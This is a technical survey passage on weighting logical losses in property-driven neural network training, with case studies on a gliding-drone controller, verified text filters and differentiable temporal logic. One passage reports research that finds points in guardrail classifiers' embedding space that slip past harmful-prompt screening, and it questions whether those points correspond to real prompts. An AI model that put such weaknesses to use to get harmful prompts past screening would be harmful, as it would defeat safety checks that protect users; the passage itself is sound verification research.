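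Splitting the input ranges into boxes is practical because these systems have at most eight inputs. Even so, the first drone model ended training with 29 million boxes. Halving each pixel's range once in a 28 by 28 image would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on the network's internal units instead to handle systems with more inputs, but they have not tried it.

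## Weighing the logical loss against task accuracy

In property-driven training, the weight λ on the logical loss controls the trade-off between task accuracy and satisfying the property. The choice of λ can affect results as much as the choice of logic.

### Why the property can cost accuracy

The prediction loss and the logical loss have no common unit, and the scale of the logical loss varies so much between logics that a weight λ that suits DL2 is probably too small for Gödel's logic.

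The gradients of the two losses can also conflict. If a network has two weights, and the gradient of the prediction loss is (1, 0) and that of the logical loss is (−1, 1), the combined gradient is (1 − λ, λ). A small step against it lowers the prediction loss only if λ is below 1, and the logical loss only if λ is above 0.5. Outside that range one of the losses increases, and the range changes as the weights change.

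Sometimes the property contradicts the data, and no choice of λ removes the contradiction. If two training images with different labels differ by less than 2ε at every pixel, their boxes overlap, and classification robustness requires both labels for every input in the overlap.

### A fixed weight and a grid

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan first compared the logics in 2023, in the preview study *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*. They gave 10% of the training images wrong labels and left out part of each dataset, so that the rules could provide information that the data lacked. For each logic and dataset, they tried 15 values of λ between 0 and 10 and kept the one with the best combination of accuracy and constraint accuracy. This took more than 300 training runs across 23 pairs of logic and dataset.

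The best weight λ for DL2 was 0.6 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 7 on traffic signs, so a good weight for one task is a poor guide for another. Results rose and fell irregularly as λ changed, and results from shorter runs did not predict those from longer ones. The authors warned that a poor choice of λ could make a supposedly bad logic outperform a good one.

The grid also didn't suit all the logics equally well. It is coarse around DL2's best values, where neighbouring points differ by up to half. The product logic's residual implication did best on CIFAR-10 at λ = 10, the end of the grid, so its optimum may lie beyond that value. In their 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues called the earlier comparison unfair because the weight had kept the logics from performing at their best.

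### GradNorm

Their replacement was GradNorm, which Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, designed for networks that learn several tasks at once. It gives each loss its own weight and adjusts the weights during training:

1. Measure the length of each weighted loss's gradient, usually in the last layer that the tasks share, and average the lengths.
2. Divide each loss by its value at the start of training, then divide the result by the average of these ratios over all losses. The outcome, r, is above 1 for a loss that is lagging behind.
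3. Set each loss a target length of (average length) × r^α, where the user chooses α.
4. Move the loss weights by gradient descent to shrink the gaps between lengths and targets, treating the targets as constants.
5. Rescale the loss weights so that they add up to the number of losses.

Suppose that both weights are 1, the prediction gradient has length 2 and the logical gradient has length 0.1. With α = 0, both targets equal the average length, 1.05, so the prediction weight should fall and the logical weight should rise. One plain gradient step of size 0.025, followed by rescaling, gives weights of about 0.97 and 1.03. If the gradients stayed the same, the weights would settle near 0.095 and 1.905, where both weighted gradients have the same length.

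A larger α gives more weight to the loss that has fallen less, relative to its starting value. If the prediction loss has fallen to 20% of its starting value and the logical loss to 60%, r is 0.5 for the prediction loss and 1.5 for the logical loss. With α = 1, the targets become 0.525 and 1.575.

Chen and colleagues found that GradNorm matched or beat an exhaustive grid search, but they tested it on tasks such as estimating depth and surface angles in photographs of rooms, where learning one task can help with another. A logical property may conflict with the labels. In the 2024 comparison, five of the eight logics fell below 20% accuracy on the class-similarity rule even with GradNorm.

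When the property holds at every input that the search found, DL2 and the fuzzy logics have a loss and a gradient of zero. The average gradient length is then half the prediction gradient's length, and r is 2 for the prediction loss, so GradNorm's target for the prediction gradient is 2^(α − 1) times its current length. If α is below 1, GradNorm cuts the prediction weight to reach this lower target, and rescaling moves that weight to the logical loss. The logical loss then has far too much weight when a violation next appears. With QLL and the STL score, the logical loss can go below zero, where r^α may not be defined.

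### The gradient-norm ratio

In the QLL paper, Flinkow and colleagues dropped the training rates and compared only the lengths:

λ = 0.5 × (length of the prediction gradient) / (length of the logical gradient).

With lengths of 2 and 0.1, λ is 0.5 × 2 / 0.1 = 10. The weighted logical gradient then has length 1, half that of the prediction gradient. If a logic's loss were a thousand times larger, λ would be a thousand times smaller and the update would be the same. (The paper states that λ lies between 0 and 1, which the formula does not ensure.)

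The factor of 0.5 protects the predictions. Even if the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the combined one has length 2 − 1 = 1 and still points the way of the prediction gradient. A small plain gradient step therefore always lowers the prediction loss on the current batch. The property has no such protection. If the angle between the gradients is more than 120 degrees, the step makes the logical loss worse. (They trained with AdamW, which rescales each coordinate, so neither statement holds exactly.)

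With this ratio, the length of the weighted logical gradient also doesn't depend on how badly the property fails. Suppose a batch has 512 images, the prediction gradient has length 2, and each violating image would contribute a gradient of length 1 before averaging. With one violation, the averaged logical gradient has length 1/512 and λ is 512. With 100 violations that all push the same way, λ is about 5. The weighted gradient has length 1 in both cases. Late in training, when the network fits its labels and the prediction gradient has shrunk to 0.01, the weighted logical gradient has length only 0.005, even if every image violates the property.

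Under DL2 or a fuzzy logic, the weighting formula divides by zero when a batch has no violations. The infinite weight times a zero gradient gives "not a number", which would spread to every network parameter. The formula includes no safeguard, although the code presumably has one, since the DL2 networks trained normally. Adding a tiny constant to the denominator is enough, because a huge weight times zero is still zero. But the weighted logical gradient then switches between zero and full strength from batch to batch. With QLL and the STL score, it stays at full strength, which may reduce accuracy.

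### Multipliers that rise and fall

All of these methods set a balance between the losses. Constrained optimisation sets a level instead: minimise the prediction loss, subject to the logical loss being at most some limit τ. The usual method treats λ as a multiplier and alternates two updates. The network takes an ordinary training step with the current λ, and then

new λ = max(0, λ + s × (logical loss − τ)),

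where s is a step size. With τ = 0, s = 0.5 and successive logical losses of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, λ goes from 0 to 0.2, 0.35, 0.4 and then down to 0.3.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that deep learning should use such methods instead of fixed penalties whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. They say that a fixed penalty may be unable to reach the right solution, that finding its weight takes repeated training runs, and that lowering the weight relaxes the requirement while looking like routine tuning.

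Minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.6, illustrates the first reason. The solution is x ≈ 0.64, where cos x is 0.8. Minimising cos x + λ sin x with a fixed λ never gives this solution, because the curve bends downwards and its lowest point is always at an end of the interval. For λ below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which violates the constraint. For λ above 1 it is at 0, where sin x is 0, well within the constraint, but cos x is as large as possible.

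This argument affects the logics differently. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical methods that penalise only the violation, and DL2's rule for comparisons has that form. With a penalty of λ × max(sin x − 0.6, 0), every λ above 2 gives exactly 0.64, because moving on to π/2 would lower the original objective by 0.8 but add a penalty of 0.4λ. QLL and the STL score use the signed difference, like the penalty that fails. So the cut-off that hampers DL2's search for violations helps here, because it stops the logical loss from reducing accuracy further once the property holds.

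To illustrate the second reason, they trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 values spanning six orders of magnitude, first as fixed weights and then as step sizes for a multiplier. No fixed weight brought the average within a point of 70%. The 14 smallest left it at 54% or less, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. The multiplier reached the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes. The classifier was 84% accurate with the multiplier, compared with 74% with the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer grid might well have found a good fixed weight, but the engineer would have had to search for it.

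*Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) reports a similar pattern on MNIST, for a network that had to classify images and keep its reconstruction error within a limit. Changing a fixed weight by a factor of ten changed the trained network drastically, while a method that updates the penalty in stages failed only at extreme settings.

### Replies to the case for constraints

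Ramirez and colleagues concede that a penalty suits a preference, such as wanting a network to treat a cat as more like a dog than a frog, because there is no threshold to enforce. They also accept that fixed penalties are simple and often give adequate results, but argue that an acceptable trade-off does not meet a hard requirement. *Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (2026) offers some theoretical support for penalties. It finds that penalties on the squared violation can work well at moderate weights when the true multipliers are small, meaning that the constraint does little harm to task performance.

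A more serious difficulty is that multipliers can fail to settle. In the cosine problem, λ rises until x jumps to 0, then falls until x jumps back to π/2, and the cycle repeats. Making λ respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated one damps the updates. According to *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025), this is equivalent to an established method that adds a squared penalty to the multiplier. With enough damping, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right answer at every limit they tested, but the damping strength is a new setting to tune.

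Constraints that hold on the training data may also fail on new data. Ramirez and colleagues reply that penalties have the same weakness. Properties over a region add another problem. The multiplier λ responds only to violations the search finds, so if the search misses them, λ falls while the property is still false.

### Multipliers on logical rules

In 2019, Nandwani, Pathak and colleagues, in *A Primal-Dual Formulation for Deep Learning with Constraints*, put multipliers on fuzzy-logic rules about language, such as "a word labelled as an organisation must be a noun or a preposition". They set each rule's loss to 0 wherever the rule held, summed the losses over all examples, and used one multiplier per rule. The sum is 0 only if every example obeys the rule. Because the sum is never negative and its limit was 0, the multipliers could never decrease.

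The same would be true of DL2. Without the cut-off, λ can fall, but averaging the loss can then hide violations. If 90% of images satisfy a QLL property with a loss of −2 and 10% violate it with a loss of 5, the average is −1.3 and λ falls. An engineer could keep the cut-off and allow a small positive τ, but this would tolerate small violations.

Nandwani and colleagues first trained without the rules, then took more and more network steps between multiplier updates, as their convergence proof requires. On three language tasks with few labels, the rules reduced violations and improved predictions. They compared their method with training without the rules and with correcting the outputs afterwards, so the results do not show how much the multiplier adds to a well-chosen fixed weight. Li and colleagues also train weights for the parts of each formula, and report that these weights make the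 size of the logical loss vary less than DL2's sums and products do.

Strictly enforcing a property over a region requires a multiplier at every input, which *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) describes as impractical in high dimensions. A second network can supply the multipliers, but if it is too small, it enforces only averages of the constraints. Using the worst input that a search finds removes the need for a multiplier at every input, since each region then contributes a single number.

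*Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (Robey and Chamon, 2021) treats robust training as a constrained learning problem and shows that it is equivalent to learning over a distribution of perturbations. The paper reports that this approach reduced the conflict between robustness and accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which includes that work, still lists the conflict as a fundamental challenge for adversarial training. Flinkow and colleagues have not yet tried multipliers when comparing the logics, so it is unknown whether multipliers would change how the logics rank under a verifier.

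### Reporting a curve instead of a point

The QLL experiments use one weighting factor, 0.5, for every logic, so each logic has only one pair of values for accuracy and verified satisfaction. On the rule about clothes and shoes, DL2 was 1.7 points more accurate than QLL with a hardness of 5 but had far fewer proofs. A heavier weight on the logical loss might have brought DL2 closer to QLL's results, or only lowered its accuracy. Training each logic at several weights and plotting the pairs would show which. If one logic has higher verified satisfaction than another at every accuracy, it is better however the reader weighs the two measures.

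Such curves take a long time to compute. Training and verification for the QLL paper took about twelve and a half days at one factor, so four factors would take about 50 days. It would be faster to draw the curve with a strong attack and verify only the most promising networks. A sweep of fixed weights can also miss parts of the curve, as in the cosine problem, while a sweep of the limit τ can in principle reach them.

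Flinkow and colleagues choose the best result in their comparisons by multiplying accuracy by satisfaction. This score gives equal weight to proportional changes in either measure, so halving accuracy from 90% to 45% leaves it unchanged if satisfaction doubles from 40% to 80%. A network with no verified images scores 0, however accurate it is. Chen and colleagues had noted that no single number measures performance on several tasks in every situation.

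Multiplying prediction accuracy by constraint accuracy has a large effect on the ranking. In the 2023 study, Łukasiewicz's logic had the highest constraint accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, 97.3%, but its prediction accuracy was only 64.6%, so its product was 0.63, below the 0.65 of ordinary training. On the class-similarity rule in the 2024 comparison, the product logic's residual implication narrowly beats DL2, although its prediction accuracy is 13 points lower. If a logic had to match the prediction accuracy of ordinary training, only DL2 would qualify. If the logics were ranked only by security under attack, Łukasiewicz's logic would come first, even though its prediction accuracy had collapsed.

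The product of accuracy and the verified share also does not measure how often a network is both right and compliant. If 90% of answers are correct and 60% of test points satisfy the property, the overlap can be anywhere from 50% to 60%, and the product, 54%, is correct only if the two are independent. For classification robustness, the property already requires the right label at the test image, so the overlap equals the verified share and multiplying by accuracy counts the same errors twice. Researchers can count the overlap directly from the results they already have, and it would make a better single figure where a full curve is impractical to compute.

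## Case studies: a drone, text classifiers and trajectories

A property of an image classifier usually covers a small cube of inputs around a given image. For a drone, a text classifier or a robot's trajectory, someone first has to decide which inputs the property should cover. Many of the problems in the three case studies below began with that decision.

### A glider that follows a line

The winged seeds of *Alsomitra macrocarpa*, the Javan cucumber, glide long distances, and engineers want to copy them in centimetre-scale drones that measure weather or pollution. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) trained a neural controller for a simulated drone of this kind. The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass and should descend along the line y = −x, one metre down for every metre forward.

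The network takes six inputs, which are two velocities, the pitch angle and its rate of change, and the horizontal and vertical positions. It returns a position for the centre of mass between 0.181 and 0.193. Lower values pitch the drone up and higher values pitch it down. For training data, Kessler and colleagues recorded 24 decisions by a conventional controller in each of nine simulated flights.

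Flinkow and colleagues used this drone to test their 2025 framework. One of their rules says that if the drone is above the line but close to it, pitching down quickly and moving fast, the controller must pitch it up. With ω for the pitch rate and v for the velocity at right angles to the wing, Kessler and colleagues' version of the rule is

if 0 ≤ x + y ≤ 2 and ω ≤ −0.12 and v ≤ −0.3, then f ≤ 0.187.

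The first condition links two inputs, which gives the region its slanted edge. To get a box, Flinkow and colleagues replaced x in that condition with the horizontal position of a test point. For a test point 10 metres along, the box then has these bounds:

- the vertical position lies between −10 and −8 metres
- ω lies between −0.36 and −0.12
- v lies between −0.61 and −0.3
- the other inputs keep their full range.

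(The framework paper prints the condition on v with the drone's other velocity. That one ranges from 0.97 to 3.49, so it could never be below −0.3 and the region would be empty.)

In the printed formula, the "other inputs" include the horizontal position, which ranges from 0.48 to 41.71 metres. The box would then contain a drone at x = 40 and y = −10, which is 30 metres above the line and ought to pitch down. The code may instead hold the horizontal position at its test-point value.

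The networks had two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the search used 50 steps from each of 80 starting points.

| Training | Prediction error | Rule holds at a random input | Rule holds under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00036 | 0% | 0% |
| DL2 | 0.00123 | 100% | 95.3% |
| Fuzzy | 0.00116 | 100% | 92.2% |

The output range is 0.012 wide, so the error rose from about 3% of that range to about 10%. Such a large increase is surprising, because Kessler and colleagues report that the 2-metre limit was chosen so that no recorded decision would break the rule. A training box wider than the rule would explain the increase.

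Every percentage in the drone experiment is a multiple of 1/64, so there were probably 64 test points. If so, DL2 beat the fuzzy logic by two test points, 61 to 59. For a rule that limits how fast the output may change, the fuzzy logic did better, with 93.8% against 71.9% for DL2. The experiment shows that both kinds of training help against the attack, but not which is better.

### What a verifier proved about the drone

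Flinkow and colleagues didn't run a verifier on these networks, but Kessler and colleagues ran Marabou, through Vehicle, on smaller networks with hidden layers of 6, 4 and 1 units. Marabou can check the slanted region directly because it accepts linear relations between inputs. For two simpler rules, Kessler and colleagues looked for the smallest distance from the line at which Marabou could prove the rule, since a smaller distance makes the guarantee more useful.

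| Rule | Ordinary | Adversarial | DL2 | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch down if at least this far above the line | 46 m | 30 m | 30 m | 27 m |
| Pitch up if at least this far below the line | 42 m | 42 m | 42 m | 42 m |

Most of these proofs are vacuous. In the ranges that Flinkow and colleagues list, the horizontal position goes up to 41.71 metres and the vertical position up to 4.20, so valid inputs lie at most 45.91 metres above the line and 41.20 metres below it. A rule about drones 46 metres above the line, or 42 metres below it, therefore covers no valid inputs, and any network satisfies it. Here the specification causes the vacuous satisfaction, whereas earlier the training did.

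The trained networks improved somewhat on the first rule, as they always pitch the drone down when it is at least 27 or 30 metres too high. But the networks trained with DL2 and Gödel's logic were meant to do this from 2 metres, and Kessler and colleagues consider the guaranteed band far too wide for real applications.

The two studies conflict on the rule about pitching up near the line. Marabou proved that every network follows it, including the one with ordinary training, while Flinkow and colleagues' ordinary network broke it at every input they sampled. The networks differ in size and the regions differ in shape. Kessler and colleagues mention the differences in structure and unresolved problems with Marabou, but don't settle the conflict. So no proof supports the rise from 0% to 95.3%. A proof should be feasible, because the network has about 100 ReLUs and six inputs, and Reluplex could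 already handle many properties of networks with 300 ReLUs in 2017.

Kessler and colleagues also checked robustness within a cube of size ε around each recorded state. Their formula lets the output change by L/ε, although a Lipschitz limit of L would allow L × ε. Dividing by ε permits a larger change in a smaller cube, so several of their 100% scores are automatic. At the strictest setting with results for both networks, adversarial training raised the share of states proved robust from 17.0% to 23.9%.

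None of these rules determines where the drone ends up, because each decision changes the next input. To analyse the whole flight, Kessler and colleagues used CORA, which computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach. After 20 simulated seconds, the set for the adversarially trained network lay within 2 metres of the line, unlike the set for the ordinary network. The adversarial training penalised steep changes in the output and used no differentiable logic. Kessler and colleagues add that the two networks may also differ in how well they learned the basic task.

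This proof covered starting heights from 1.43 to 4.29 metres and fixed the other five starting values. With wider starting sets, the computed set grew until the program crashed. Even the narrow set had to be split into pieces and the flight equations simplified, and some runs took more than eight hours.

A benchmark comes with its region and rule already chosen, so it could not have revealed the slanted edge or the empty thresholds. But the case study covers only one simulated drone in still air, with 216 recorded decisions, which is too little evidence to judge which training method suits controllers in general.

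### Cubes that contain almost no sentences

Some proposed laws would require a chatbot to admit that it isn't human when asked. An operator could use a filter to recognise such questions, and might want proof that the filter doesn't miss rephrased versions. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, built one filter for these questions and another for medical queries, which a chatbot should perhaps not answer.

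In each filter, a large language model turns the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers intended to place sentences with similar meanings close together. A small classifier with 128 hidden units then uses 30 such numbers to label the sentence. The verifier checks only this classifier.

The obvious region is a small cube around each embedding, as for images. With a radius of 0.005, ERAN, a less precise verifier than Marabou, proved that the classifier gave the right label throughout 88.7% of the cubes around robot questions and 97.9% of those around medical queries. To find out whether the cubes contained other sentences, Casadio and colleagues generated variants with typos, missing words, changed tenses and similar edits. Only 1.95% of the 144,500 variants of robot questions fell inside any cube, as did 10 of the 11,209 variants of medical queries.

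A variant falls inside a cube only if all 30 numbers stay within the radius. If each number independently had a 90% chance of staying within it, all 30 would do so only 4% of the time. Language is also discrete, so most points in a cube don't correspond to any sentence, whereas every point in a cube of images (with valid brightness values) is an image.

### Boxes built from variants

Casadio and colleagues instead edit or rewrite a sentence several times and embed all the versions. They rotate the axes to line up with the directions in which the versions differ most, and take the smallest box along those axes that contains every version. They then train the classifier with PGD inside these boxes, with a separate step size for each coordinate.

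The training loss is cross-entropy, itself a special case of QLL, so this is property-driven training in which only the region is new.

In the table, "trained" means the search for violations used the same kind of region as the proof. ERAN checked the cubes with a radius of 0.005, and Marabou checked the rest.

| Region | Variants inside | Proved, ordinary | Proved, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, cubes of 0.005 | 1.95% | 88.7% | 98.2% |
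| Robot questions, cubes of 0.05 | 38.5% | 1.8% | 18.5% |
| Robot questions, boxes from word edits | 47.7% | 11.7% | 45.1% |
| Medical, cubes of 0.005 | 0.09% | 97.9% | 99.6% |
| Medical, cubes of 0.05 | 28.5% | 38.0% | 62.6% |
| Medical, boxes from rewritten sentences | 28.7% | 61.6% | 82.2% |

For robot questions, the boxes are about as large as the wider cubes but contain more variants and lead to more proofs. For medical queries, the boxes also lead to more proofs. Their average volume is 200 times that of the wider cubes, but they contain only 28 more of the 11,209 variants.

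Training on boxes lowered accuracy by about one point on each task. Adding the variants to the training data without a search left the proved share almost unchanged for robot questions and cut it from 61.6% to 38.2% for medical queries.

The 47.7% is probably an overestimate, because the test variants come from the same original sentences as the boxes, and partly from the same editing rules. Some edits, such as changing the tense of the only verb, have just one possible result, so a "new" variant may already have been used to build the box. The test is also weak evidence about questions that people phrase from scratch.

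The two measures also need to be combined, because a variant benefits only if it falls inside a proved box. If the proved boxes contain a typical share of the variants, about 22% of the robot variants (0.477 × 0.451) and 24% of the medical ones lie inside one. Casadio and colleagues don't report these figures.

The choice of verifier mattered more than most training choices. On the same medical classifier and boxes, α,β-CROWN proved 88.4%, Marabou 82.2%, ERAN 57.4% and CORA 29.1%.

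### How a text filter can pass for the wrong reason

Casadio and colleagues drew boxes only around sentences that the filter should catch, so a filter that flags every sentence would pass every check. They accept false alarms in order to miss nothing, but training can produce many of them. With one of the larger embedding networks, the share of robot questions that the filter caught rose from 87.3% to 99.8%, while the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 96.7% to 60.2%. Half of the sentences in the dataset are robot questions, so if the filter flagged everything, about 50% of its alarms would be correct. Boxes around ordinary sentences would counter this, but those sentences share no common meaning that a box could enclose.

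The boxes can also contain sentences of the wrong class. Casadio and colleagues asked the chatbot Vicuna to rephrase sentences from the robot dataset. In a sample of 50 rephrased sentences, one annotator judged that 20% no longer matched their label, and another judged that 24% didn't. For example, Vicuna turned a question about chatting to a human into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" A box built from such sentences covers some that the filter shouldn't flag, so a proof over the box certifies the wrong behaviour. Casadio and colleagues recommend reporting how many boxes contain a sentence of the other class. Small changes to pixels rarely cause this problem, so image benchmarks don't reveal it.

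Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied similar boxes to guardrail classifiers, which screen prompts for harmful content. They trained three, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and drew boxes around the internal representations of 10,000 toxic texts. They verified only the last step, which is a weighted sum followed by an increasing function, so a short formula finds the corner of each box with the lowest score. For all three classifiers, every arrangement of boxes contained a point that the classifier would let through.

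Kezins and colleagues call these points safety holes, but a corner of a box may be far from any real prompt. Suppose three toxic prompts have representations (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the classifier flags a point if 1.5 − x/2 − y is positive. The prompts score 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the classifier flags all three. The smallest box around them also contains (2, 1), which scores −0.5. Because the score is linear, every point in the prompts' convex hull scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring prompt. If the classifier flags all the sampled prompts, any hole therefore lies in the part of the box outside their convex hull.

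Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they can't convert such a point back into text. They also fitted the representations with bell-shaped distributions, which give less weight to empty corners. At the best threshold, the classifiers covered 90% of the fitted distributions for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. The researchers didn't retrain any classifier on the violations, so it is unknown whether property-driven training would remove them, or whether removing them would stop any real prompt.

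### From a temporal formula to a gradient

The software library STLCG turned formulas of Signal Temporal Logic into differentiable operations that a training program can use. It worked backwards through a sequence one time step at a time, which is slow for long sequences. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) replaced this loop with a calculation that handles all the time steps at once.

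The robot near the wall shows how it works. Its margins at four steps were 2, 0.5, −0.5 and 1, and the rule was that at each of the first three steps it must be clear of the wall now or one step later. The program copies the list of margins into one column per starting step and masks every entry outside that column's time window:

| Step | Window from step 1 | Window from step 2 | Window from step 3 |
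|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | masked | masked |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | masked |
| 3 | masked | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | masked | masked | 1 |
| Largest | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The masked entries hold a very large negative number, so they never affect the maximum. A graphics processor can compute all the columns at once. The rule's score is the smallest of the three maxima, 0.5.

With the plain minimum and maximum, the whole gradient goes to the margin at step 2. The library also offers smooth versions, one of which uses the same soft maximum and minimum as QLL. With a hardness of 1, this version gives a score of 0.16 instead of 0.5 and spreads the gradient across all four margins, with values of 0.11, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.29.

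Backpropagation then computes the gradient with respect to the robot's velocities. If each velocity applies for 0.1 seconds, increasing the first velocity away from the wall by 1 metre per second moves the robot 0.1 metres farther away at steps 2, 3 and 4. The slope of the score with respect to that velocity is therefore 0.1 × (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.29), or about 0.09. The third velocity affects only step 4, so its slope is about 0.03. If a network chose the velocities, backpropagation would use these slopes to compute the gradient for its weights.

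The other smooth version, a weighted average, gives wrong results in a step-by-step loop because its result depends on how the values are grouped. It gives 1.58 when applied to 2, 1 and 0 at once, but 1.47 if the loop combines 2 and 1 first and then combines the result with 0. Masking avoids this error.

Kapoor and colleagues timed both libraries on six formulas, with sequences of up to 512 steps. On a graphics processor, the new library typically took about 95% less time in JAX and 85% less in PyTorch, two common programming frameworks. On an ordinary processor it was usually faster, but in JAX the "until" operator took about nine times as long as in the old library. "Until" needs a three-dimensional mask, so its memory use grows with the cube of the sequence length.

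A time window can also extend past the end of a finite recording. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a signal that rises from 0 to 7 and the rule "the signal exceeds 0 at some point one to three steps from now". The last step has no later values. If the program repeats the last value, the score there is 7, and if it fills the gap with a large negative number, the score is −100,000. The same recording can therefore satisfy or violate the rule depending on this setting. A formally defined loss, such as the one that Chevallier and colleagues verified in Isabelle, has to specify the choice in its definition.

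### Paths that satisfy the formula about half the time

Kapoor and colleagues used the score to steer a diffusion model, which generates a path by removing noise from a random one in many small steps. At each step, the gradient of the score nudged the path towards satisfying the formula. The first task was to stay in one region for a while and, near the end of the path, to stay in a second region. The second task joined two such stays with "until". They generated 128 paths for each task, of which 62.5% satisfied the first formula and 52.3% the second. They report no rates for unguided paths, so the effect of the guidance on these rates is unknown.

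A 52.3% success rate can still be useful if the robot can plan before it moves. Checking one finished path against a formula takes a short calculation and no verifier, so a planner can discard paths that fail and draw again. If the draws are independent, the chance that ten in a row fail is about 0.06%. The check covers only the planned path, so if the robot slips or a person steps in its way, the path it follows may break the rule.

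Making the masks smooth lets gradient descent adjust the time limits in a formula as well as the path. In a planning example, the robot had to stay in a region during a time window and also visit a goal. The optimiser shortened the window from 68% to 47% of the available time. A term in the objective rewarded longer windows, which kept the optimiser from shrinking the requirement to almost nothing. An engineer who lets training change the specification needs a similar safeguard, and has to check afterwards that the final specification is still worth satisfying.

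The speed measurements should apply to other robots, because the calculation depends only on the formula and the length of the sequence. The satisfaction rates come from one diffusion model and two tasks on a flat map, so they may not generalize.

Kapoor and colleagues did not formally verify a controller running in a loop with its surroundings. Such a check would have to cover every starting state in some region, as CORA did for the glider over a narrow range of heights. Shi and colleagues proved their controllers stable over larger regions by checking a condition on a single time step, which avoids following the system for many steps. A formula such as "visit both regions and then stay in the second" has no equally simple one-step condition, so a proof would have to track how much of the task the robot has completed.
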